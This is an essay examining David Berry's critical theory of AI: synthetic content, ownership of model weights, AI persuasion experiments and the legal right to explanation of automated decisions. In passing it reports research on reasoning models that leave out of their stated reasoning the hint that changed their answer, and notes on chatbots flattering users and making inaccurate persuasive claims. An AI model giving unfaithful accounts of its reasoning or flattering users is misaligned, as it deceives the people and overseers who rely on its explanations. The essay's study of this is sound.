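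Berry also cites the 1.6 billion fake accounts that Meta removed, a figure from the company's Community Standards Enforcement Report. His main text presents it as a quarterly rate in 2022, while a footnote gives it as the number for early 2022, so it is unclear whether the rate held all year. He suggests on this basis that synthetic engagement may exceed human interaction. Removals can't show that, because they count only the accounts Meta caught. One operator could register thousands of accounts in a day and lose them all before any posted. The comparison would require an estimate of how many fake accounts survive and what they do.

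The same paper introduces "post-consciousness", which Berry contrasts with the Marxist idea of false consciousness. Someone with false consciousness misreads her real interests because of ideology. A worker might blame her low pay on her own laziness, and a colleague could change her mind by showing her the company's accounts. In post-consciousness, the boundary between a person's own consciousness and a synthetic one blurs, because machine-generated material has continually shaped the experience she uses to judge. Pointing to the facts would not be enough to correct her, since machines would have partly shaped her sense of what counts as real.

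It is hard to distinguish post-consciousness from ordinary cultural influence. Sermons, newspapers and advertisements have long shaped how people think, and Adorno and Horkheimer made a similar complaint about film and radio. Berry's examples, the trance-like use of TikTok and the rise of "fake news", fit the older concepts about as well as the new one. Post-consciousness would also affect critics, and Berry asks how they can be certain that the Inversion hasn't shaped their own faculties, but he gives no test. Since he still expects criticism to work, he must think the change is partial, in which case its extent would have to be measured.

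### Three inversions in one

Berry revised the concept in *Inversions and Vectors* in April 2026. He says the 2025 version conflated three separate moments, and he gives each a German name from Marx's vocabulary.

*Umschlag* is a tipping point at which a growing quantity changes how the whole works. If enough pictures online are synthetic, viewers stop assuming a photographer took them, even on the same sites they used before. *Verkehrung* is a reversal in which the product comes to control its producer. A designer who used to draw now chooses among a machine's outputs, and the past work compressed into the model's weights limits what she can make.

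*Verwandlung* is a transformation that keeps the outward form and so hides what has changed. Berry compares it to inverting a chord, as when the notes C, E and G are rearranged as E, G and C but still form a C major chord. He then says that the "root note" has changed in the cultural case, which spoils the comparison because a musical inversion keeps the root and changes the lowest note.

Separating the three makes the idea easier to test. The numbers for streams and accounts are evidence only about the tipping point. Someone would have to study design studios to find out whether designers have lost control of their work, and test audiences to find out whether they notice the substitution. But Berry also redefines the tipping point as a change of medium, from digital formats to vector spaces, more than a matter of how much content is synthetic. This protects the claim from bad statistics,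 but it also means that a low count of synthetic pictures would no longer be evidence against it.

### Who owns the vector space

In *Vector Theory*, Berry develops the economic side of the reversal of producer and product. He starts from media theorist McKenzie Wark's idea of a "vectoralist class" that profits from controlling the channels through which information moves. Berry argues that AI companies control something more basic, the space in which a model gives words their meaning. In *The Vector Medium*, he contrasts this with earlier digital formats. Anyone could encode text in Unicode or a web page in HTML without a company's permission, and ownership applied to the content, the networks and the software. Now companies own the encoding itself. They spend up to billions of dollars training a model, keep its weights secret or license them, and charge for access by the token.

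Berry explains the change with two terms from Marx. Under *formal subsumption*, capital takes over existing work without altering how people do it, as when a factory owner pays weavers a wage to weave as they did before. Under *real subsumption*, capital remakes the work itself, as when weavers tend power looms that set the pace. Berry says that scraping the internet for training data is formal subsumption because companies take texts as their writers left them. Training is real subsumption because it turns those texts into coordinates in a space that the company owns.

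The second half of this fits Marx poorly. The power loom changed weavers' daily work, whereas training changes only a copy of a text, and its author goes on writing as before and may never learn that a company used it. Real subsumption seems a better name for what happens afterwards, when a translator stops translating and spends the day correcting machine drafts, at a rate based on the assumption that the machine did most of the work. Berry's designer, who chooses among outputs, is closer to Marx's weaver than the author whose text was scraped is.

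Berry's point about human feedback is more persuasive. At this stage of training, people compare a model's outputs, and developers adjust the model towards the preferred ones. Berry notes that without this adjustment, an image model can move smoothly from a dog to a cat through in-between creatures he calls "dats" and "cogs", all equally valid as coordinates. No company could sell a system that moved so freely between categories, so companies pay workers, often in places with cheap labour, to mark outputs as acceptable or unacceptable. In Berry's reading, this work turns a model into a product.

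*Generation Vector* connects this to the fourth premise. Berry argues that feedback training rewards agreeableness, so people who spend much of their time with chatbots get less of the practice at being contradicted that democratic argument requires. Sarah, 17, told him that compliments from AI reinforce people's beliefs "even if they are objectively wrong". But saleability can't fully explain human feedback, because a public hospital with nothing to sell would also want to train a model not to invent drug doses. Commerce does explain who writes the raters' instructions, and why those instructions might give so much weight to pleasing the user.

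In *Real Abstraction Without Exchange*, Berry explains where this kind of calculation comes from by drawing on the economist and critical theorist Alfred Sohn-Rethel, who held that abstract thought grew out of trade. When two people agree on a price, they set aside everything that makes a coat different from a length of linen and treat both as amounts of one thing, whether or not they realise it. Berry finds the same structure in a language model, which places words about carpentry and words about philosophy in one space. As further evidence, he cites Leo Impett and Fabian Offert's discovery that Geoffrey Hinton, later a pioneer of deep learning, used Marx's account of exchange value in his 1977 doctoral thesis to explain how a program could compare competing hypotheses about a visual scene, with probability as the common measure.

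The Hinton passage is striking, but it concerns scores for hypotheses, not positions for words. Some common measures also don't come from the market. A thermometer puts soup and steel on one scale without anyone having to trade them. A price also reduces a coat to a single number, whereas a word's vector has many, which is why a model can still distinguish carpentry from philosophy.

A note to the same essay makes a simpler argument that does not depend on any of this. Whoever controls training decides important features of the space, and people who only type prompts cannot change them. That is a real inequality of power, though open-weight models reduce it, because anyone with enough computing power can download one and train it further. Berry replies that companies release the product but keep the means of making it, including the data, the infrastructure and the expertise. He calls such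 openness "revocable". That is true of future models, but a company can hardly recall weights that thousands of people have already copied.

### Whether the owners can change minds

Ownership of these systems would matter most to democracy if it let the owners change what people believe. *The Explainability Turn* offers as the most striking example Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that used Facebook data to build psychological profiles of voters and promised to influence them. Commentators linked it to the Brexit referendum and the 2016 election of Donald Trump, but Berry concedes that the efficacy of its techniques "remains contested". The affair shows that there was a market for such promises but does little to establish whether anyone could keep them.

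A recent field experiment comes much closer to the kind of influence Berry fears. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up, the second used an unmodified chatbot, and the third used the unmodified chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no policy question, while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

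This result is awkward for Berry, whose theory gives most weight to influence that people don't notice. It doesn't refute him, because the chatbot could argue only when the subject came up, and the outcome was an opinion on one policy rather than a habit of thought. An infrastructure that determines which subjects come up might have more effect. But that claim now needs evidence, and eight weeks is long enough for a strong effect to have appeared.

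*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on open persuasion, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the main design, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had helped to choose the topics and prepared in advance. AI still moved opinions by 4.6 points more than they did. In a separate test, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and one with a professional canvasser raised it by about 7 pence.

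Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on participants' opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla think survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because people outside an experiment can decline the conversation. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the persuasive power AI shows in studies has not carried over to the real world.

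Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, separates persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. On that definition, an open conversation with a chatbot might even exercise the faculty that Berry thinks autocomplete bypasses. Results from Hackenburg and colleagues make this less reassuring. The AI they tested was more persuasive than coached debaters and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When they limited it to human speed and message length, the number fell to about 12 and its advantage disappeared. Inaccurate claims persuaded about as well as accurate ones, and participants' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what they read was wrong.

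Persuasive models can give reasons faster than people can check them. The companies that build these models therefore have a kind of power, because they decide which positions a model will argue for and how accurate it has to be. The experiments don't show that AI has weakened anyone's judgement, since they didn't compare heavy users of AI with other people, and voters may have been just as poor at spotting false claims in a leaflet.

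## Explanation as a democratic right

Berry's fifth premise is that democracy needs citizens who can explain and contest decisions. In *Explanatory publics*, Berry (2021) argues that a society is democratic only if its citizens can develop a capacity for explanatory thought, the ability to ask why something happened and judge the answer. An explanatory public is a group of people who use this capacity to question institutions and the technology those institutions run on. Berry adds a "social right to explanation", which he calls social because he wants it to extend beyond what a court would enforce, to a general expectation that anyone who exercises power through a computer owes people reasons.

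Berry defends the premise mostly on grounds of legitimacy. Computers help decide who gets bail, a loan, insurance or welfare benefits, and people who are turned down often can't find out how the decision was made. If nobody can trace an unfair outcome to its cause, the institution responsible can't correct it, and people start to see it as remote and inexplicable. *Explanatory Publics* also raises the concern that wealthier people can buy technology that helps them think, while everyone else gets technology that nudges them. Berry's example is the Kindle, which Amazon sells more cheaply with advertisements on the lock screen.

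Taken literally, the premise is too demanding. Few voters could explain how a central bank sets interest rates, yet their countries are still democracies. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Seth Lazar defends a more modest duty of explanation, which people in power owe first to the political community. They need not explain every decision, but if called on, they must be able to explain any of them or supply the material others would need to do so. On this view, democracy needs some people who can follow and contest automated decisions, such as journalists, opposition politicians and campaigners, and a wider public that can follow their arguments. Berry's word "publics" allows for this, since members of a public can divide the work.

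### One refused loan

In *The Explainability Turn*, Berry asks what would count as an explanation. Suppose a bank starts every loan applicant at 700 points, deducts 70 for a missed payment in the past year and 50 for three or more addresses in two years, and refuses anyone below 600. Leila has missed one payment and lived at three addresses in those periods, so she scores 580 and the bank refuses her.

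Berry starts with the philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim, who divided an explanation into two parts. The *explanandum* is the sentence describing what needs explaining, such as "the bank refused Leila's application". The *explanans* is the set of sentences that account for it. In their model, the explanans must include a general law, be testable, and logically entail the explanandum. "The bank refuses every score below 600" and "Leila scored 580" meet the logical requirement, but Leila could fairly say she has learned almost nothing from them.

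Berry suspects that this model, which comes from natural science, fits computers badly. The loan example shows one reason. Nobody chose the law of optics that explains why an oar looks bent in water, but somebody at the bank chose 600, so Leila can ask whether it was a good choice.

People also explain things by their purposes. "The system was trying to avoid bad debts" sounds satisfying because people explain one another's actions this way, but Berry warns that such explanations encourage people to imagine a personality inside the machine. Hempel and Oppenheim had already pointed out that these explanations can be untestable metaphors. A purpose explains more when it belongs to people. If the bank's managers wanted fewer defaults, the minutes of their meetings might show it.

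"Explanation" can also mean an act or a product. If a bank employee sits down with Leila to explain a decision, the explanation is an act, and we can ask how long it took and whether she could interrupt. A refusal letter is a product, and what matters is the information in it. Berry thinks European law deals mainly with products, which pushes companies to seek wording that protects them legally. He would prefer a public to "walk" through a contentious decision step by step. But here he has shifted from the process of explaining to the process of computing. In Leila's case the two are almost the same, because the computation is a short sum. With a large neural network, the steps would be millions or billions of multiplications, and an hour with someone who knew the system would help her far more than going through them.

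Berry takes another distinction from Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale, between explaining a model and explaining one person's case. The bank could publish its list of factors and deductions, or it could tell Leila how she lost her 120 points. With her own breakdown, Leila could see that the missed payment belonged to a previous tenant. A tenants' union could use the published list to show that the bank penalises people for moving, which is hard on renters.

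Explainability, the demand for an explanation that the affected person can use, is easy to confuse with several related terms. Bernhard Rieder and Jeanette Hofmann write about *observability*, the conditions under which outsiders can watch a system at work. For example, a regulator with continuing access to the bank's refusals could see whether renters fare worse. Berry regards observability as an administrative idea, useful for regulation, whereas he wants explainability to serve critique. *Interpretability*, in Zachary Lipton's work, concerns whether people can understand the model itself, and Berry considers it closer to his own idea of explainability.

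*Understandability* is Berry's own term for adding the kind of interpretation practised in the humanities to causal and technical explanation. He used it as early as 2019 in a project outline published by Normative Orders, a research centre at Goethe University Frankfurt. Leila would understand her refusal in this sense if she could see why the bank treats moving house as a sign of unreliability, and could argue that she moved because her landlords kept selling their properties. Berry has not developed the idea much, and gives it little more than a paragraph in the 2023 article.

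### What the law requires

Berry's legal starting point is Recital 71 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main data protection law. Under this recital, someone subject to a fully automated decision should be able to obtain an explanation of it and challenge it. But recitals only guide interpretation and are not binding. Article 15, which is binding, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that this created only a limited right to be informed about how a system works in general, with no right to learn why it reached a particular decision. Berry thought their reading rather narrow.

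The Court of Justice of the European Union largely settled the matter in February 2025 with *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. The case concerned a woman, known as CK, whom a mobile operator had refused a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment rated her a poor credit risk. The judges held that Article 15 of the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how the mechanism works and the result it produced. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, however complex, clearly enough for the person to understand which of her data it used. It cannot just send her a formula or a detailed account of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. This conflicts with a literal reading of Berry's walk through the algorithm.

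Dun & Bradstreet had also claimed trade secrecy. The judges ruled that a company that makes this claim must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs both sides' interests. Austria could not keep a general rule that put trade secrets first.

The judges also suggested that the Vienna court could accept an account of how far the result would have changed with different data. Computer scientists call this a counterfactual explanation, and Wachter, Mittelstadt and Chris Russell had proposed it in 2018. Berry objected that it avoids explaining the algorithm and makes the individual responsible for changing. Such an explanation can also be true but incomplete. Leila would have scored 650 without the missed payment and 630 without the third address, and either score would have got her the loan. If the bank mentioned only the payment, she would not learn that it had also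 penalised her for moving.

The right under the GDPR covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that a score itself counts as the decision if the lender draws strongly on it, so a bank cannot necessarily avoid the right by having a clerk sign the refusals.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers more of the decisions that people make with a computer's help. Someone adversely affected by a decision based on the output of certain high-risk systems, including those for credit scoring, can ask the organisation using the system to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where other EU law does not already provide this right.

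However, National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the obligations for high-risk systems in areas such as credit, employment and education from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is outside the chapter that contains most of those obligations but relies on that chapter's definition of high risk, so it is debatable whether a borrower can use it before December 2027. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the Act will not take full effect until 2028. For now, Leila has a safer claim under the GDPR.

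### Explanations that persuade without being true

Berry warned that a legal duty to explain could tempt companies to write persuasive explanations instead of transparent ones. CK's case suggests how this could happen. Dun & Bradstreet told her it had given certain data about her equal weight, and the information it supplied showed that her credit standing was very good. Yet the assessment behind the refusal had rated her unable to afford €10 a month. The Vienna court saw clear signs that what the company had told her did not match the facts.

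Language models make the problem harder because they can write a fluent reason for anything. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave two models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one answer. When the hint made a model switch to the suggested answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models date from early 2025, and newer ones may differ. But a bank that used a model to assess applications and write the refusal letters could not assume that the letters gave the real grounds.

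The experiment also suggests a remedy, testing an explanation against the system's behaviour. If the bank claims that Leila's address didn't matter, someone can change the address and run the application again. An expert appointed by the Vienna court proposed another check, in which Dun & Bradstreet would give CK her own data, the formula, and a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. She could then see whether the explanation she had received was consistent with those scores. The Court of Justice did not make such a list a general requirement, but if the material involves other people's data or trade secrets, a regulator or court can examine it for her.

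### Who can use an explanation

Checks like these depend on people being able to carry them out, and Berry argues that computation is weakening that ability. He calls this a contradiction in the notion of explainability. People might struggle to understand the explanations they are given and need visualisation software to help, which would make them more dependent on computers.

The contradiction is less severe if the loss is partial, and the experiments on students and programmers found only that people learned less of a particular skill. Asking for reasons and arguing about them also exercises the ability Berry wants to protect, and he recommends education for the same purpose. People can also get help, as CK did from a lawyer, a data protection authority and eventually the expert. But more than five years after an Austrian federal court ruled for her in October 2019, she was still trying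 to get the ruling enforced. Most people would give up on a dispute over a phone contract much sooner.

Pamuk argues in *Beyond Transparency* that when governments publish technical details of their algorithms, the experts who can interpret them, who often work for the companies that built the systems, gain power over both officials and the public. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses a tool that scores the risk of maltreatment for children referred to its welfare service. The county published much of its data and welcomed outside studies. Researchers then disagreed about whether the tool was biased by race or against the poor, but the debate stayed mostly among academics. The families had little say over the system, even though they had plenty of information about it.

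### Opaque people and accurate machines

Some critics think it is unfair to demand that machines be explainable. In *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Da Silva discusses the objections that systems nobody can explain are often more accurate and that doctors' decisions are often opaque too. Da Silva thinks the most plausible political demand is that institutions justify using AI at all, which they could do even for a system nobody can explain.

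Bank managers are opaque too. One who dislikes Leila's accent can write "insufficient income" on the form, and may even believe that is the reason. Pamuk answers that people can plead their case with a human official, and that automation removes that chance. A model can also apply the same mistake to every applicant, while a prejudiced manager affects only those at one branch.

The appeal to accuracy is strongest where people agree on what the system should get right. A patient with a suspicious scan mainly wants to know whether she has cancer, and might reasonably choose the more accurate system over the one that explains itself. Leila, by contrast, can argue that a bank should not hold her landlords' decisions against her, even if the penalty for moving house improves its predictions of default. More accuracy wouldn't settle that argument, so the case for explanation is stronger in lending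 than in reading scans.

### Explaining the institution

Berry's later work creates a problem for his own remedy. If the opacity of neural networks is "ontological", as he wrote in 2026, because their weights don't represent anything, then a bank using one could not truthfully tell Leila how the model reached its result in her case. Any reasons in the letter would be a story added after the calculation. Berry already doubted in 2023 that people can translate every computation into terms they can interpret, as explainability assumes. Even if "ontological" is too strong, the bank would still have this practical problem with any network too large to read as a whole.

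The 2025 judgment suggests one solution. If complexity does not excuse a company from explaining its decisions, a lender that cannot explain a model arguably should not rely on it alone for decisions. The right to explanation would then limit which systems lenders may use, and the bank could go back to something like its points table.

Pamuk proposes another, which is to explain the institution. Pamuk's "system-level justification" covers why officials chose to optimise one measure over another, how well the system does so, and who gains and loses. Leila's bank would have to explain why it predicts default within a year, why the cut-off is 600, how many reliable borrowers that excludes, and whether they are mostly renters. Answering these questions doesn't require reading the model's weights.

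Pamuk's best example is the algorithm that the British government used to assign school-leavers' grades in 2020, after the pandemic cancelled their exams. Almost 40% of students received lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools suffered most. Telling each student what would have raised their grade would have hidden this pattern. Officials explained that they had wanted to prevent grade inflation and keep results in line with past years. This explanation let the public connect the choice to its effects. Protests followed, and the head of the exam regulator and the education department's most senior civil servant lost their posts. But the algorithm did not use machine learning, so the case is better evidence that explaining choices has political value than that the approach would work for a neural network.

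Explaining the institution would serve Berry's purposes well. It fits his view that people and companies make computational systems what they are, and it would still be possible even if he were right about the weights. It also fits Lazar's view that the duty is owed to the community. But it wouldn't tell Leila that the bank had confused her with a previous tenant, so she would still need access to her own data and some explanation of how they affected her score. Pamuk is also writing about governments, whose officials answer to voters. Private banks don't answer to voters, so a regulator would have to demand the justification and be able to act if it was inadequate.

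### Working with the models

Berry has also tried using language models himself. *AI Sprints* (Berry, 2025) proposes a method for researchers in the humanities and social sciences, based on earlier "book sprints" and "data sprints" in which teams wrote or analysed data together over a few intensive days. In an AI sprint, a researcher works with a language model for perhaps one to five days. She chooses the question and the theory, and the model processes the material into what Berry calls intermediate objects, such as summary tables or coded interview excerpts. She examines these for patterns and gaps, revises her instructions and repeats the process, keeping a record of the prompts and failures.

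Berry most wants to avoid *cognitive delegation*, in which the researcher leaves the interpreting to the model. In his example, a model sorting interviews about insecure work might produce themes such as "wellbeing" and "work-life balance". These look sensible but may come from management literature, and they leave out questions about power. In *productive augmentation*, the researcher keeps control of the argument and uses the model for the labour. *Cognitive overhead* is the effort of managing the model, which can eventually cancel out the time saved.

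Berry derived these categories from building educational software with Google's Gemini. On his first attempt, he asked Gemini to extract material from loosely structured documents, and it kept producing more complicated and more broken code, which it recommended in a cheerful tone. On his second, he worked out what was wrong with the extraction, chose a better approach himself, and had Gemini write the interface. Once the code reached around 1,000 lines, Gemini began to confuse versions and restore features he had rejected. Berry expected models to improve at this, and they have.

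The method is consistent with his critique in that the researcher can compare a table of themes with the interview transcripts, so she doesn't have to trust the model's account of itself. But Berry also advises asking the model what criteria it used, and the hint experiment suggests that the answer may leave out what mattered. The researcher would do better to treat such answers as guesses to test against the transcripts.

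The trial is also a weak test of the method, because Berry tried it on software but recommends it for interpretation. As he points out, broken code usually fails visibly, whereas a bad interpretation can still read well. He did not compare AI sprints with ordinary research on the same interviews. He acknowledges that researchers come to depend on companies whose priorities differ from theirs, and that someone working alone with a model loses the colleagues who would have disagreed with her. He suggests combining AI sprints with traditional collaboration so that other people can still object.
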